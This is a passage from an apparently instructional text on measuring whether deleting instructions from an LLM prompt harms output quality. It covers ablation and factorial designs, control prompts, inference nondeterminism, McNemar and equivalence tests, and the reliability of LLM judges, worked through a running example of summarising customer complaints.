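Judgment here means assessment by a person or an LLM judge. The third column affects how scores are calculated. Yang and colleagues told their judge to count a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If a fifth of complaints involve a promised refund, a prompt whose summaries never mention refunds would still score 80 percent on the refund requirement. Scoring each conditional requirement only on the inputs where it applies avoids this problem.

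### The standard and the largest tolerable loss

Under the simplest standard, a summary is acceptable only if it meets every requirement that applies to it. Some requirements, such as the number of bullet points, may only be preferences, and the tester has to decide in advance which ones are.

The tester also needs to decide how large a drop in the acceptance rate would be tolerable in exchange for a shorter prompt. The limit has to be above zero, because no finite test can show that omitting an instruction has exactly no effect. A better way to set it is to estimate how much work the failures would create. If the company sends 10,000 summaries a month, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more bad summaries. If a manager spends six minutes sorting out each one, that adds ten hours of work a month, which is a lot in exchange for deleting a sentence.

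One overall limit is not enough when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose the company tolerates a two-point drop in its overall acceptance rate, and only 2 percent of its complaints involve a promised refund. Deleting the refund rule could then spoil half of the refund summaries and lower the overall rate by one point, which is within the limit. The refund requirement therefore needs its own limit, measured on refund complaints alone.

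### Choosing the inputs

The inputs should resemble what the prompt will meet in use, including rambling complaints and ones with no clear request. They also have to include enough cases of each conditional requirement. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs a developer has to read to have probability $p_s$ of noticing at least one violation:

$$N = \frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1-p_{\text{relevant}}\;p_{\text{violated}}\;p_{\text{noticed}})}$$

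The three probabilities in the denominator are the chance that the requirement applies to an input, the chance that the output then violates it, and the chance that the reader notices. For the deleted refund rule, the first two are 0.2 and 0.5, so a reader who never misses a violation must read 29 summaries for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A reader who notices half of the violations must read 59.

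These numbers are only for discovering that a problem exists. Measuring its size takes more cases, because a random sample of 100 complaints contains only about 20 that involve refunds, and each of those moves the refund acceptance rate by five points. The tester can include extra refund complaints and correct for them afterward. Suppose half of the test complaints involve refunds. With the rule, the model's summaries pass for all the refund complaints and 93.75 percent of the others. Without it, they pass for half of the refund complaints and still 93.75 percent of the others. A simple average over the test complaints gives an omission effect of 25 points. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 20 and 80 percent, gives acceptance rates of 95 percent with the rule and 85 percent without it, so the correct effect is 10 points.

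Every version of the prompt should run on the same inputs. For *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built systems in which one model passes its output to a second. They wrote ten prompts for each of the two and ran all 100 pairs on the same 30 questions. Across three tasks and two models, differences between questions accounted for 19 to 91 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of prompt for either model in the pair never accounted for as much as 1 percent. If two prompts had received different questions, chance differences between the questions could easily have outweighed any difference between the prompts.

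### Fixing the model and its settings

The tester should record the exact model version, temperature, amount of reasoning and output length limit, and keep them the same for every prompt. The tester should also run the test through the interface the company will use, because a chat app may add its own instructions.

Settings are hard to match between models. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five older OpenAI models on 164 Python problems. Four ran at temperature zero with a limit of 512 tokens. The fifth, o3-mini, accepted only a temperature of 1, needed a limit of 4,096 tokens to leave room for its reasoning, and did not support system messages, so its role instruction went into the user prompt. Any difference between o3-mini and the others may therefore come partly from the settings. Comparing prompts on the same model avoids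 this problem.

A provider can also change something during the test. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment on a DeepSeek model that ran in eight batches, each containing every prompt once, so a change between batches would affect all the prompts alike. If the tester ran the full prompt on Monday and the shortened one on Friday, the measured effect of the omission would include anything that changed in between.

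### Four ways to build the variants

The table compares how much testing four designs require for a prompt with $k$ optional features. The last column assumes seven features, 200 complaints and one output per complaint.

| Design | Question it answers | Prompts | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | Can the current prompt do without this feature? | $k+1$ | 1,600 |
| Add one at a time to a bare prompt | What does this feature contribute by itself? | $k+1$ | 1,600 |
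| Full factorial | What does each combination of features achieve? | $2^k$ | 25,600 |
| Cyclic | Does stating this requirement help the model meet it? | $k$ | 1,400 |

Scoring outputs can take more model calls than generating them. In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues collected 42,000 outputs and checked each against 20 requirements, which took 840,000 further model calls.

### Removing one at a time, and the masking problem

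Removing features one at a time measures the omission effect directly, and it suits someone who already has a working prompt and wants to delete a single instruction. It can badly mislead someone who wants to delete several. Suppose a prompt includes both an instruction to write bullet points and an example of a bulleted summary. The acceptance rates below are invented for illustration:

| | With the example | Without the example |
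|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 92% | 91% |
| Without the instruction | 90% | 62% |

Deleting the example lowers the score by one point, and deleting the instruction lowers it by two. A tester who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither matters and delete both, which would lower the score by 30 points. Removing them one at a time hides their effect because either one is enough to specify what the summary should look like.

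The interaction measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$92 - 91 - 90 + 62 = -27$$

The instruction adds 29 points to the bare prompt (91 − 62) but only 2 to the prompt that already has the example (92 − 90). The difference, 2 − 29, is the same −27. Part of this interaction is inevitable, because adding the separate gains of 29 and 28 points to 62 would give 119 percent, which is impossible. Even so, deleting both the instruction and the example loses 30 points (92 − 62).

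The arithmetic example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* may show masking in a real prompt. One component told the model to report a smaller number than it had calculated, and removing it changed none of the five sampled answers. But when the researchers removed the unit conversion instead, one of the five answers was 30 rather than 60, apparently because the model had followed the instruction to report a smaller number. One answer is weak evidence, but it shows how an instruction with no measurable effect in the full prompt might have one in a shorter prompt.

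This problem is well known in research on assigning credit to the parts of a system. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes a case where two components play the same critical role but only one is needed. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one component at a time gives both a value of zero.

An easy safeguard is to add one prompt that lacks every feature whose separate removal seemed harmless. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* that ablations should routinely include such joint removals. They used a five-part prompt to have a model check security alerts. In the masking case, the extra prompt would score 62 percent and expose the problem, though with more features it would not identify which ones were masking each other. The tester could instead delete one feature and then repeat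 the test on the shorter prompt. Once the instruction is gone, removing the example lowers the score by 28 points, so the tester would keep the example.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 30 points between the two features. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, define it for a prompt component as the average amount that the component adds to the prompts that could include it. With two features there are only two amounts to average, what the feature adds to the bare prompt and what it adds when the other is already present:

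$$\text{instruction} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(91-62)+(92-90)\big] = 15.5$$

$$\text{example} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90-62)+(92-91)\big] = 14.5$$

The Shapley shares add up to 30 points, the difference between the full and bare prompts. They reflect what the two features contribute more fairly than the separate removals do, but a decision to delete something should rest on the acceptance rate of the prompt that would remain. The instruction's share is 15.5 points, for example, yet deleting it alone lowers the acceptance rate by only 2 points. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value and yet add nothing once all the others are present.

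### Adding one at a time

The opposite approach starts from the bare prompt and adds each feature separately. It suits someone writing a new prompt. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) used it as a pilot when screening 15 instructions for solving school mathematics problems, such as "Think through this step by step." The pilot ran the bare prompt and 15 prompts with one instruction each on 50 problems, a total of 800 model calls.

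In the masking example, this method would show gains of 29 and 28 points and make both features look essential, even though either one is enough. It can also miss a feature that helps only together with another, such as a rule that refers to categories defined elsewhere in the prompt.

Running both one-at-a-time designs takes 16 prompts for seven features. If adding a feature to the bare prompt improves the results a lot, but removing it from the full prompt makes them only slightly worse, the feature probably overlaps with another one. Comparing the two designs doesn't identify the other feature, but it narrows down the combinations worth testing.

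### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of features, so it can reveal every interaction. The number of prompts doubles with each feature, from 8 for three features to 1,024 for ten. Lauziere and colleagues ran 8,192 prompts for the single problem "3+2=", varying which of ten worked examples were included and which of seven instructions, if any, was used. This was feasible because they needed only the probability of the next token. The separate effects of the parts explained 72 percent of the variation for one model and 77 percent for the other. The probabilities had no sampling noise, so most of the remaining variation presumably came from interactions.

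Features can also interfere with each other instead of overlapping. Jadhav and colleagues combined three output formats, three roles and three degrees of urgency, which made 27 prompts and, with 164 problems and five models, 22,140 outputs. They measured the interaction as

$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{role}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

where $Y$ is the percentage of problems solved and each $\Delta$ is the effect of adding one feature to the bare prompt. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8 percent with the bare prompt. The separate effects of asking for JSON (a structured data format), assigning an expert role and adding moderate urgency came to a gain of 11.6 points, so the combined prompt should have reached 85.4 percent. It scored 73.2, an interaction of −12.2. Someone who tested each feature by adding it alone would have expected a clear improvement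 and gotten a slightly worse prompt than the bare one.

The formula combines the interactions between pairs of features with the interaction among all three, so it does not show which combination caused the drop. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the size of the drop suggests. In one test, Jadhav and colleagues compared the best single-feature prompt with the worst three-feature prompt, and picking the extremes from many noisy scores exaggerates the difference. When they compared the JSON-only prompt with the same three-feature prompt, the 6.1-point difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The newer GPT-4.1 showed no consistent interference, with an average interaction of +1.3 points.

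Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction in any of their six combinations of task and model, in a test that cost about $80. But they tested for interactions between the prompts of two separate models, and they swapped whole prompts instead of deleting parts. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that an instruction and an example in the same prompt don't interact.

A sensible compromise is to test every combination of the few features that seem likely to overlap or conflict, and keep the rest fixed. For the bullet-point instruction and its example, that means four prompts: one with both, one with only the instruction, one with only the example, and one with neither.

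### Stating each requirement equally often

When the list of requirements is long, a cyclic design keeps the number of prompts manageable. Suppose there are six requirements, A to F, and each prompt states three in a row, wrapping around at the end. The six prompts are ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF, EFA and FAB. Each requirement is stated in three prompts and left out of three, and the prompts are about equally long. Yang and colleagues used this design with 20 requirements, ten to a prompt.

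This works well if the tester scores each requirement separately and compares how often the model meets it when the prompt states it and when it doesn't. It works badly for measuring effects on the acceptance rate of the whole output. Suppose stating A or D raises acceptance by three points and stating C or F lowers it by three. Each of the six prompts contains exactly one helpful and one harmful requirement, so all six have the same acceptance rate and the test can't detect any of the four effects. This happens because neighbors such as A and B often appear together, while A and D never do.

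Xie, Lekivetz and Deng reduce this problem by also balancing how often each pair appears together. From their 15 instructions they could form 455 prompts with three instructions each, and they tested sets of 21. Because every prompt had exactly three instructions, the results could only rank the instructions against each other. They could not have distinguished 15 harmless instructions from 15 equally harmful ones.

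They therefore compared the top and bottom three instructions with the bare prompt on new problems. The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, solved about 83 percent of these with no added instructions. For eight of the nine sets of prompts, the bottom three lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The largest gain from any top three was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A small screening test is thus better at finding harmful instructions than helpful ones.

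### Control prompts

Even a clear omission effect can have more than one explanation. Deleting the refund rule removes information, but it also changes the wording of the prompt, shortens it, and moves the complaint closer to the other instructions. Three kinds of control prompt help separate these explanations. The figures below are again invented and give the acceptance rate for 50 complaints that involve a promised refund.

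| Prompt | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 100% |
| Three reworded versions of the full prompt | 98% to 100% |
| Refund rule deleted | 50% |
| Refund rule replaced by an irrelevant sentence of equal length | 52% |
| Refund rule in a second wording | 98% |

The reworded versions keep all the information, so they show how much the acceptance rate changes when only the wording does. If their acceptance rates had ranged from 50 to 100 percent, the 50-point drop after the deletion would not have been unusual. Çelebi and Penczynski made such versions by translating their prompts into Turkish or German and back. In prompts without worked examples, this changed accuracy by less than one point for all four models they tested. A person should check that the rewording hasn't dropped any instructions.

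The irrelevant sentence tests whether the prompt's length or the position of its parts explains the effect. For example, "State any refund that the company has promised" might be replaced with "The company moved its head office last spring", which also has eight words. Acceptance stays near 50 percent, so the missing information caused the drop. If acceptance had returned to 100 percent, the content of the rule could not have been the reason.

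Irrelevant text can affect results, particularly with weaker models. Çelebi and Penczynski added large amounts of it to their prompts and found no effect on GPT 5.4, but it did affect the smaller models when the prompt had no worked examples. The choice of filler also matters. To test whether an instruction in a document was necessary, *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) compared deleting the instruction with replacing it with a sentence describing itself as background context and not "an actionable requirement". That sentence is still a kind of instruction, so it is less neutral than a remark about the head office.

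If prompt length is likely to matter, the tester can vary it deliberately. The DeepSeek experiment in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* used long and short versions of its prompts to estimate the effect of length separately from that of the role. Jadhav and colleagues only recorded the number of tokens and acknowledge that their prompts grew longer as they added features, so their results cannot show how much of the interference came from length.

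The second wording of the rule might be "If the company has agreed to a refund, say so." It tests whether the effect comes from the requirement or from the way the original rule was worded. This control is most useful when deleting an instruction seems to make no difference. Suppose the original rule had been "Note the refund status where relevant", and the model left out half of the promised refunds with or without it. The omission effect would be zero, and the tester might conclude that the prompt does not need a refund rule. If a clearer wording raised acceptance to 98 percent, that would show that the prompt does need the rule and that the original wording was the problem.

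## Scoring the outputs and comparing the prompts

After running every version of the complaint prompt, the tester marks each summary as a pass or a fail. The tester then has to work out whether a difference between two acceptance rates comes from the missing instruction or from chance.

### Why identical prompts give different outputs

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in theory produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

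Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company, explains why the order in which numbers are added changes from run to run. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. Everything after that token may then change too.

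According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. They began to diverge at around the 103rd token. When the calculations did not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Longer outputs have more opportunities to diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also says this, and adds that models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1 vary less.

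How often outputs change depends on what counts as a change. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in about 24 percent of runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in about 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Many of these texts may have been equally acceptable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements.

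### How many repeats to run

A tester with a fixed budget can run each complaint several times or test more complaints. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, compared the value of the two. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs of each. The variance of a model's average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

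where $N$ is the number of problems and $R$ the number of runs per problem. The term $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chance of success differs between problems, and $\mu_w$ measures how much results vary between runs of the same problem. Repeats shrink only the second term, while extra problems shrink both.

In about 80 percent of cases, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to measure run-to-run variation, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. They also warn against counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results, because doing so made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been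 for predicting performance on new problems.

These figures are for one prompt's score at a temperature of 0.3. Repeats can help more when the tester compares two prompts on the same inputs, because a complaint that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. In the extreme case, where deleting the role changes no complaint's chance of success, all the remaining variation is between runs. Five repeats would then narrow the interval for the omission effect by 55 percent, since $1 - 1/\sqrt{5} = 0.55$. They still wouldn't reveal failures on kinds of complaint missing from the test set.

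Running the full prompt twice also shows how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same. If 14 of 200 complaints switch between pass and fail across the two runs, a similar number of switches after a deletion is no evidence that the deletion had an effect.

### A test on 200 complaints

Suppose the company tests its prompt on 200 complaints, 20 of which involve a promised refund. Each version of the prompt produces one summary per complaint, and 184 of the full prompt's summaries are acceptable. In the table, a complaint is "lost" if its summary passed with the full prompt but failed after the deletion, and "gained" if the reverse happened. All the numbers are invented.

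| Removed | Passed | Lost | Gained | Omission effect (points) | 90% interval | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 182 of 200 | 8 | 6 | 1.0 | −2.1 to 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Format | 150 of 200 | 40 | 6 | 17.0 | 11.8 to 22.2 | below 0.000001 |
| Refund rule | 173 of 200 | 16 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 to 9.2 | 0.027 |
| Refund rule, refund complaints only | 8 of 20 | 11 | 0 | 55 | about 37 to 73 | 0.001 |

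The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the complaints whose result changed. If the role made no difference, a changed complaint would be as likely to be lost as gained, like heads or tails in a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 6 about 79 percent of the time, so the result for the role could easily be due to chance. For the format, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 6 would occur in fewer than one in a million sets of 46 tosses.

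With $b$ complaints lost, $c$ gained and $n$ in total, the standard error of the omission effect is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

For the role, the standard error is $\sqrt{14 - 4/200}\,/\,200$, or 1.87 percentage points. The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so removing the role could plausibly have lowered the acceptance rate by as much as 4.1 points or raised it by as much as 2.1.

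Deleting the refund rule reduced passes from 19 to 8 among the 20 complaints with a refund. The number of passes among the other 180 stayed at 165.

McNemar's test treats the wording of the two prompts as fixed, so its p-value doesn't measure how other wordings would have done. Sclar and colleagues used the same test to compare models on 1,000 inputs and often found that one model was significantly better than another with one prompt format and significantly worse with a different format. Those models were from 2023, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

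### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "harmless"

A high p-value can come from a test that is too small, so the 0.79 doesn't prove that the role is unnecessary. Suppose a tester tries only the 20 refund complaints, and a deletion makes three of them fail and none newly pass. The pass rate drops by 15 points, but the p-value is 0.25. If none newly pass, at least six must fail, a drop of 30 points, before McNemar's test reaches the usual 5 percent threshold. Accepting a deletion whenever the result is non-significant would therefore make deletions easier to justify with smaller tests.

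An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the deletion has an effect too large to ignore, and the tester needs data to rule that out. Before the test, the tester chooses the largest tolerable loss and uses it as a margin in both directions. The tester can then check whether the whole 90 percent interval for the effect lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a large loss and one against a large gain.

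The interval for the role, −2.1 to 4.1, lies within a margin of 5 points but not within one of 3, so a company that can tolerate a loss of 5 points can delete the role. If it can tolerate only 3, it doesn't have enough evidence to delete the role, though it has no evidence of harm either. It can then keep the role or test more complaints.

A company that just wants a shorter prompt may not mind if the acceptance rate rises. It then needs to check only the upper end of the interval, which makes this a non-inferiority test. The conclusion for the role is the same, since 4.1 is below 5 and above 3.

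### How many complaints the test needs

The answer depends mainly on the margin and on the share of complaints whose result changes between the two prompts. If the true omission effect is zero, the number needed for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of changed results and $m$ is the margin. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level of the two tests, and 1.282 from the 80 percent chance that both succeed. Removing the role changed 7 percent of the results, so a 3-point margin requires

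$$n \approx \frac{8.56 \times 0.07}{0.03^2} \approx 670$$

A 5-point margin needs about 240 complaints, and a 1-point margin needs about 6,000. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of complaints.

The assumption of a zero effect is optimistic. If deleting the role lowers the pass rate by one point, a test with a 3-point margin needs nearly 1,100 complaints, because only two points separate the true effect from the limit. If only losses matter and the true effect is zero, about 480 are enough. Running the two prompts on separate sets of complaints would take many more, about 1,400 per prompt for the 3-point margin when 92 percent of summaries pass. Many published comparisons are too small for margins this tight. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, with 99 problems, their test could not reliably detect a difference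 of less than about 5 points between their two prompts.

For a severe failure, such as leaving out a promised refund, it can be simpler to put an upper limit on the shortened prompt's failure rate. Twenty passes out of 20 are limited evidence, because a prompt that fails 14 percent of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 tests. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs 59 refund complaints without a single failure, and to rule out 1 percent, 299.

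### Testing several omissions at once

A tester who checks seven harmless omissions, each at the 5 percent level, has about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent ($1 - 0.95^7 = 0.30$). Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

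The thresholds for the four rows of the table are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The p-values for the format and the refund complaints fall below their thresholds, but the p-value for the refund rule's effect on all complaints is 0.027, just above its threshold of 0.025. The tester can therefore confirm the harm from the 20 complaints to which the rule applies, but not from the overall rate. Relying on those 20 complaints is fair only if the tester planned that comparison in advance. Otherwise the tester could search through many groups of complaints until one showed an effect.

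Correcting for false alarms makes harm harder to detect, which is a problem for someone who wants to delete instructions, because the more dangerous mistake is to declare a harmful omission safe. The chance of making that mistake at least once also grows with the number of omissions tested. For five features, the tester can divide the 5 percent level by five and so use a 98 percent interval for each. The role's interval then runs from −3.3 to 5.3 points, and the role no longer meets even the 5-point margin.

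### Scoring with code and with people

A short program can count bullet points or search for a card number, and it gives the same result every time. But it can also enforce a requirement nobody asked for. For example, a program that recognizes only lines starting with an asterisk will reject three good bullets that start with hyphens. The tester should read some of the summaries that the program rejects, particularly those from the prompt without the format instruction, which leaves the model free to use other forms.

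People can judge whether a summary gets the facts right, but they don't always agree with each other. The share of summaries on which two raters agree can be misleading when most summaries pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters scored independently. Suppose two raters each pass 92 percent of the summaries and agree on 90 percent of them. They would agree by chance on $0.92^2 + 0.08^2 = 85.3$ percent, so kappa is only $(0.900 - 0.853)/(1 - 0.853) = 0.32$. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

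The raters shouldn't know which prompt produced a summary, and they should see the summaries in random order. A rater who expects the shorter prompt to do worse may score its summaries more strictly.

### Scoring with another model

An LLM judge costs far less than a person, but its verdicts depend on how its own prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five wordings of the same scoring instructions. When they repeated an identical prompt at a temperature close to zero, the judges gave the same verdict 89.8 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Changing the wording lowered kappa to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to an average of 0.40 according to its results table. Human annotators given the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80.

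The verdicts were more stable when the question was more concrete. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judge checked whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, but 0.26 when it rated the overall quality of a dialogue. No kind of rewording consistently improved agreement after a Holm correction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) used a model to label texts and found that rearranging the clauses of the instructions moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3 points from the original, which was not statistically significant.

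For the complaint test, this favors asking the judge a separate question about each requirement, such as "Does the summary mention the refund that the company promised?", and giving it the complaint along with the summary. The judge's wording, model and settings should stay the same for every version of the complaint prompt. Combining verdicts from several wordings is more robust, but five wordings cost five times as much as one. Subasic and colleagues developed a selective version that kept 86 percent of the benefit at about twice the cost of a single wording.

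A newer judge may score outputs differently from an older one. Subasic and colleagues compared scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and found a kappa of 0.82 on tasks with objective answers but only 0.25 on summaries. They conclude that judging summaries is inherently difficult. The comparison alone can't show which model was closer to human judgment.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the omission effect

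If a judge passes a share $s$ of the acceptable summaries and fails a share $t$ of the unacceptable ones, and these shares are the same for both prompts, then

$$\text{measured effect} = (s + t - 1) \times \text{true effect}$$

A weak judge tends to make omitting an instruction look safer than it is. Suppose the judge passes 95 percent of the acceptable refund summaries but also passes 40 percent of those that leave out the refund. The true effect of 55 points is then multiplied by $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$, so the measured effect is about 30 points. If the judge passes 95 percent of summaries whether or not they mention the refund, the measured effect is zero.

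When the error rates differ between the prompts, the bias can favor either prompt. For example, judges tend to score longer outputs higher, and deleting "Write three bullet points" may well make the summaries longer. The prompt without that instruction could then score higher because of the extra length. Judges that compare two outputs can also favor the one in a particular position. *ProSA* (2024), a study of prompt sensitivity, swapped the positions and corrected for length to address these problems.

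The tester can estimate $s$ and $t$ by having people score a random sample of the summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes earlier work on relevance judgments in which human review of 6 to 16 percent of the labels was enough to estimate a model's error with 95 percent confidence. That would be 48 to 128 of the 800 summaries from the four prompts. A random sample of 100 might contain only about ten failures, so people should check extra refund cases. Reading every pair in which the judge's verdict changed also makes sense, and for the role there are only 14.

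### Separate scores and side-by-side comparisons

Judges can also miss lost content because nothing in the output shows that it is missing. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions, such as how gradient descent works, and added an arbitrary restriction to each. The restrictions banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however", and two banned commas along with something else. Banning commas shortened the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

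The researchers then had GPT-4o mini score the answers in two ways. The restrictions appeared to lower quality by an average of 3.5 percent when it rated each answer alone, but by 23.4 percent when it compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. For the ban on lists, the separate scores showed no loss, while the side-by-side scores showed a loss of 12.9 percent. The shorter answers were accurate and coherent, so there was little to mark down without a fuller answer to show what was missing.

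Part of the gap may come from the criteria. The separate ratings covered informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the figures for the side-by-side comparisons measured comprehensiveness, on which a shorter answer naturally does worse. Models also produced both sets of scores. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that readers would have found the answers 23 percent worse, but it is a good reason not to rely on general quality scores given in isolation. The experiment also added unusual restrictions, so it doesn't estimate how much harm a typical omission does.

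A side-by-side comparison can't replace the acceptance rate, because both summaries may be acceptable, or neither. It is most useful for finding requirements that the tester forgot to list. If a judge or a person repeatedly prefers the full prompt's summaries because they mention a deadline, the tester can ask the manager whether deadlines matter. If they do, the tester should add the requirement to the list before running a new test on fresh complaints.

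### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research is an artifact of rigid scoring. Besides the large drop in Gemma-2's variation, they found that model rankings were more stable when an LLM judge scored the answers. They ranked four open models on the same science questions under each of 12 templates. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 when they scored the models by the probabilities of the answer options and 0.92 with the LLM judge. Replacing the judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o mini hardly changed the results.

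Scoring with code can be as stable as scoring with an LLM judge if the code accepts equivalent answers. On competition mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal, and its scores varied about as little as the judge's. The problem was that some scoring methods were too rigid, and using an LLM judge is only one way to avoid that.

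Their argument has limits. In the hardest set of science questions, human annotators found that 48 percent had right answers under some templates and wrong ones under others. The average score was stable partly because these changes canceled out. The judge also had an easier task than scoring complaint summaries, because it only had to compare each answer with a known correct one. That helps explain why Hua and colleagues found judges dependable when Subasic and colleagues did not. Another difference is that Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models under test, while Subasic and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions.

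Whether a rejection is an artifact of the scoring depends on the task's requirements. Suppose 40 summaries fail once the format instruction is removed, and 36 of them have the right facts but more than three bullets. If only a manager reads the summaries, those 36 failures are an artifact of the strict bullet count. But the failures are real if the summaries have to fit a form with three fields, and a lenient judge would wrongly pass them. Recording a separate result for each requirement shows the tester which kind of failure caused the drop.

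### What the published indices measure

Researchers have proposed several indices of prompt sensitivity, all designed for prompts that mean the same thing. They therefore count any change in the output as a fault, and none shows whether leaving out an instruction made the output acceptable or unacceptable.

The simplest comes from FormatSpread, the method of Sclar and colleagues. It is the difference between the best and worst average scores among a set of prompt formats:

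$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the average score with format $p_i$. To save money, FormatSpread uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. If the set contains only the full and shortened prompts, the spread is the absolute value of the omission effect. With more prompts, the spread can grow through chance alone. If 7 percent of results change between any two runs of the same prompt, ten runs on the same 200 complaints will typically have a spread of about 4 points.

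ProSA's PromptSensiScore looks at individual inputs. For each input, it averages the absolute difference in score over all pairs of prompts, and then averages the results over the inputs:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \left|Y_{ij} - Y_{ik}\right|$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the score for input $i$ with prompt $j$, and $K$ is the number of prompts. With two prompts and pass-or-fail scores, this is the share of complaints whose result changed. Removing the role gives 14/200, or 0.07. It would also be 0.07 if all 14 changes had been losses or all had been gains.

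Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use probabilities in place of scores. Suppose $K$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_K$ lead to the responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$. Their index averages over all ordered pairs of different prompts:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j \ne k}\frac{\left|\log P(y_k \mid x_j) - \log P(y_k \mid x_k)\right|}{L_k}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of tokens in $y_k$. The index measures how much a response's probability changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Suppose two prompts each lead to a 20-token summary. Switching prompts changes the log probability of one summary by 6 and of the other by 2, so $\psi = \frac{1}{2}(6/20 + 2/20) = 0.2$. Chatterjee and colleagues deliberately leave out correctness, because accuracy is the same for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and one that gives a different wrong answer each time. A harmless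 change of style can therefore raise the index as much as a missing refund. The calculation also requires the probabilities of whole responses, which many commercial services don't supply.

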